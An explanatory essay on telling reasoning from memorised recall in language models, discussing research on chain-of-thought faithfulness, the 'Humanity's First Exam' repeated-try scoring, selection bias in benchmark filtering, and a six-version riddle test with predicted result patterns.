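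Reading a model's written steps is not enough to show that it used them to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that the steps may seem to lead to the answer when the model took it directly from the prompt.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model had settled on an answer before its written reasoning revealed it. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they used another language model to check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer.

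On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mainly require recall, the first two methods could often predict the final answer from the start, well before the reader could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and internal activity moved towards the answer together. The researchers measured the mismatch as the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B showed a weaker contrast, with 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

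Famous riddles probably resemble the recall questions more than the science questions, so written reasoning may be least informative on riddles, where a tester most wants to detect recall. But a model that reaches an answer early has not necessarily memorised it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models could sometimes solve school maths problems without writing any reasoning, and noted that they might have remembered the answers or worked them out internally.

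Judges also struggle to tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models' reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error. The first doubt did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read such solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score the measurements would allow.

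Du and colleagues also found that with thinking mode, 61% of solutions had a good chance of success from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without it. Every restart includes new reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer will also have a good chance of success from the first step. Their conclusion that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write therefore doesn't follow.

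*Measuring AI Reasoning* accepts that written reasoning can be unfaithful but treats this as something to measure and improve. It adds that some tests of faithfulness are too strict because they require a model to mention every cue that influenced it. Grading the reasoning on riddles is still worth doing to catch wrong explanations, but it is weaker evidence against recall than testing the model on a changed puzzle.

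### Humanity's First Exam

Success on a single try is weak evidence that a model can succeed again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, including one to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026).

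Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, independently on each try. Its chances of succeeding at least once in four tries, and of succeeding in all four, are

at least once = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

all four = p⁴

If a model has a 0.97 probability (*p*) of answering a puzzle correctly on each independent try, the probability that at least one of four tries is correct (pass@4) is above 0.9999, and the probability that all four are correct (pass^4) is about 0.89. Pass@1 is the score on a single try.

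The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and 100% on the family version of pass@4. On the stricter family version of pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. According to Faisal, a family counts as correct on this measure only if all 16 answers are correct, four for each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

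If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The leaders did much better, so their errors must cluster in certain families. Astra got 2.2% of all answers wrong, and those errors fell in 7.6% of families, so it must have got about 29% of the answers in those families wrong, or four to five out of 16. Most of its errors therefore come from particular questions that are hard for it.

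These failures show that a model is unreliable, but not that its correct answers came from memory, because a model that works out every answer can still make mistakes. A model that has memorised an answer might also repeat it on every try and get a perfect pass^4 score. Failure on a variation after success on the seed would look more like recall, but Kelly and colleagues wrote new seed prompts that had not leaked. The family score also combines failures on repeated tries with failures on variations, so on its own it cannot show which is more common.

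Much of the exam doesn't resemble a riddle either. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A tester interested in riddles would learn more from the 228 prompts that contain only text.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues accepted a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter removes questions that are too easy to be useful, and probably many memorised ones. It also changes what the score means, because the models' failures helped decide which prompts were included.

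If a model always answers 950 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the other 50, it will score about 97.5%. If a tester keeps only the questions that the model fails at least once in four tries, about 47 will remain, and the model will score about 50% on them. Its score falls only because the remaining questions are its known weak spots.

The effect on the exam's published scores is probably smaller, because the leading models are newer than the five used to choose the seeds. The scores still do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a stricter filter in a test of expert knowledge. The makers of that test removed every question that an AI answered correctly during testing, so low early scores were partly a result of its design.

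Filtering can also affect comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that questions chosen to defeat one model may be unduly hard for similar models. Kelly and colleagues used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so there were fewer chances for a question to enter the exam because an OpenAI model failed it. This could favour newer OpenAI models if they share weaknesses with the older one. OpenAI's models hold the top two places on single tries, but they may simply be better.

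*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it circular to score models on questions chosen using those same models' answers. A tester can reduce the problem by using one group of models to choose the questions and another to take the test. Scoring a random sample of all candidate questions, including the rejected ones, would show how much this selection lowered the scores.

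*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that such filters can remove every question that tests a skill models have already mastered, and don't ensure the remaining questions are valid. It suggests using an ordinary test often and holding occasional contests to find questions that models fail. Google DeepMind's public contest, which runs until 15 December, is meant to find everyday questions of that kind to keep the exam up to date.

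If a tester chooses puzzles because a model solved them, some of those successes will have been luck, so the score will tend to drop on the next run even if the puzzles stay the same. Running the original puzzles again alongside the changed versions would show how much of a drop comes from this.

### One riddle in six versions

One of the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues collected is about two fathers and two sons who catch three fish and have one each. They are a grandfather, a father and a son, because the man in the middle is both a father and a son. A tester could turn it into this small set:

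| Version | Text | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Two fathers and two sons went fishing. They caught three fish and shared them all out, one each. Who were they? | A grandfather, a father and a son |
| Reworded | A fishing party came home with three fish, exactly one for each member. It consisted of two sons and two fathers. Who were they? | A grandfather, a father and a son |
| Changed answer | Two fathers and three sons went fishing. They caught four fish and shared them all out, one each. Who were they? | Four people in three generations, such as a man, his father and his two sons |
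| Changed answer with hint | The same text, followed by "One person can be both a father and a son." | As above |
| Trick-free | Two fathers and two sons went fishing. They caught four fish and shared them all out, one each. Who were they? | Four people, such as two men with one son each |
| Cut short | Two fathers and two sons went fishing. Who were they? | Three or four people, since the text does not settle it |

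Every version uses the question "Who were they?" because "How is that possible?" would suggest a trick. The hint goes with the changed riddle because, with the original, it might only trigger recall of the memorised answer. A full test would also include an irrelevant hint, such as "The weather was fine all day." The version that stops before any mention of the fish is a partial-input test.

Item recall, template recall and inference each predict a different pattern of results. In the table, "old answer" means the grandfather, father and son:

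| Version | Item recall alone | Template recall | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Right | Right |
| Reworded | Right if the model recognises the riddle | Right | Right |
| Changed answer | No stored answer, so a guess | Old answer | Right |
| Changed answer with hint | Probably still a guess | Old answer | Right, perhaps more often than without the hint |
| Trick-free | No stored answer, so a guess | Old answer | Right |
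| Cut short | Old answer | Old answer | Three or four people |

The first two rows do little to distinguish reasoning from recall. The most informative error is giving the old answer to the changed or trick-free version, because that answer leaves one of the four fish without an owner, and a solver who compared the number of people with the number of fish would notice.

Some patterns of answers remain ambiguous. If a model solves the original and gives some other wrong answer to the changed version, it may have memorised the original, or it may have found the family relationships harder to work out with three sons than with two. Only a test with people can show how much harder the changed version is. If a model gives the old answer only to the trick-free version, it may have assumed that the asker meant three fish. To check this, the tester could repeat the question with a note that the numbers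 are correct. The short version is the weakest of the six, because a model might recognise the famous riddle and answer the question the asker probably had in mind.

Getting every version right is strong evidence of inference but not proof, because the model may have learned from other riddles that one person can fill two roles. That rule alone doesn't solve the trick-free version, since the model also has to check whether the rule fits the numbers. But Fascendini and colleagues have published the version with four fish and its answer, so newer models may have memorised that too. A version with eight fish, two for each person, would be safer.

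A single riddle can't show whether a model is reasoning or recalling, since any one result may be a slip. Suppose a model is tested on the original and changed versions of 60 riddles. It solves only the original version of 20 riddles and only the changed version of 5. Its score is then 15 riddles, or 25 percentage points, lower on the changed versions, with a standard error of √(20 + 5)/60, or about 8 points.

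Repeated tries would help separate slips from stable errors, but the tester shouldn't demand perfection. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right has only a 48% chance of getting all six versions right on four tries each. The tester learns more by counting how often the old answer appears among the errors on the changed and trick-free versions. Random slips should produce many different wrong answers, whereas template recall should keep producing the old answer of grandfather, father and son.
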